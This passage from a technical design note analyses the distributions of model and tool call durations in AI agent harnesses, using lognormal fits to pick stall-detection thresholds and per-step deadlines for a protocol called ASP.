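|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5.7 s | 22 s | 1.4 min |
| Tool calls | 0.3 s | 14 s | 3.6 min |

A lognormal curve fitted to the median and 90th percentile of model call times has a σ of about 1.1, close to the constructed example. It predicts that one call in 1,000 will take longer than about 150 seconds. The true figure is probably higher, because the curve puts the 99th percentile at 67 seconds and the measured value was 84.

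The durations of tool calls vary far more. *CODA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives finer figures from the same data, with 95% of completed tool calls finishing within 30.013 seconds and 99% within 180.002 seconds. A lognormal curve with a σ of about 2.9 fits these figures fairly well and puts the limit that one call in 1,000 would exceed at about 29 minutes. The 29-minute figure is an extrapolation, and the data may not record how long healthy calls would have taken, because values so close to 30 seconds and 3 minutes suggest that many calls ended at a time limit.

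Other measurements show a similar difference. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found tool times ranging over several orders of magnitude. *Held While Waiting* (2026) measured a median of 4.23 seconds for 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, and notes that a model's response time depends mainly on how much text it generates. A harness that caps the length of replies can therefore set a fairly tight time limit on model calls.

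A short time limit on tool calls would cut off much of the useful work. In Zhu and colleagues' data, only 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but these accounted for 85% of the time spent in tools. If the session log does not grow during a call, ProgressWatch's 120-second alert would go off for at least one tool call in 100. On the fitted curve, about one call in 150 would run past 300 seconds, when the agent is due to be killed.

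A tool's name only partly indicates how long a call should take. Reading or editing a file takes milliseconds to seconds, but Claude Code's tool for running commands can take milliseconds to minutes, because the command may list a folder or build a program. Claude Code also has a tool that asks the user a question. Under ASP, the harness should report that call as waiting for input, so that the user's absence does not count as a stall.

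Gosmar and colleagues advise setting the stall time for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task. However, the draft provides a field for it only in the registration message, which an agent sends once. A single value long enough for a 29-minute build would leave a hung model call undetected for 29 minutes. As under Kubernetes, the harness can set a deadline for each step, for example 40 minutes for a build. ASP's stall time can then be longer than any of these deadlines, say 45 minutes, and serve only to detect a harness that has failed to enforce them.
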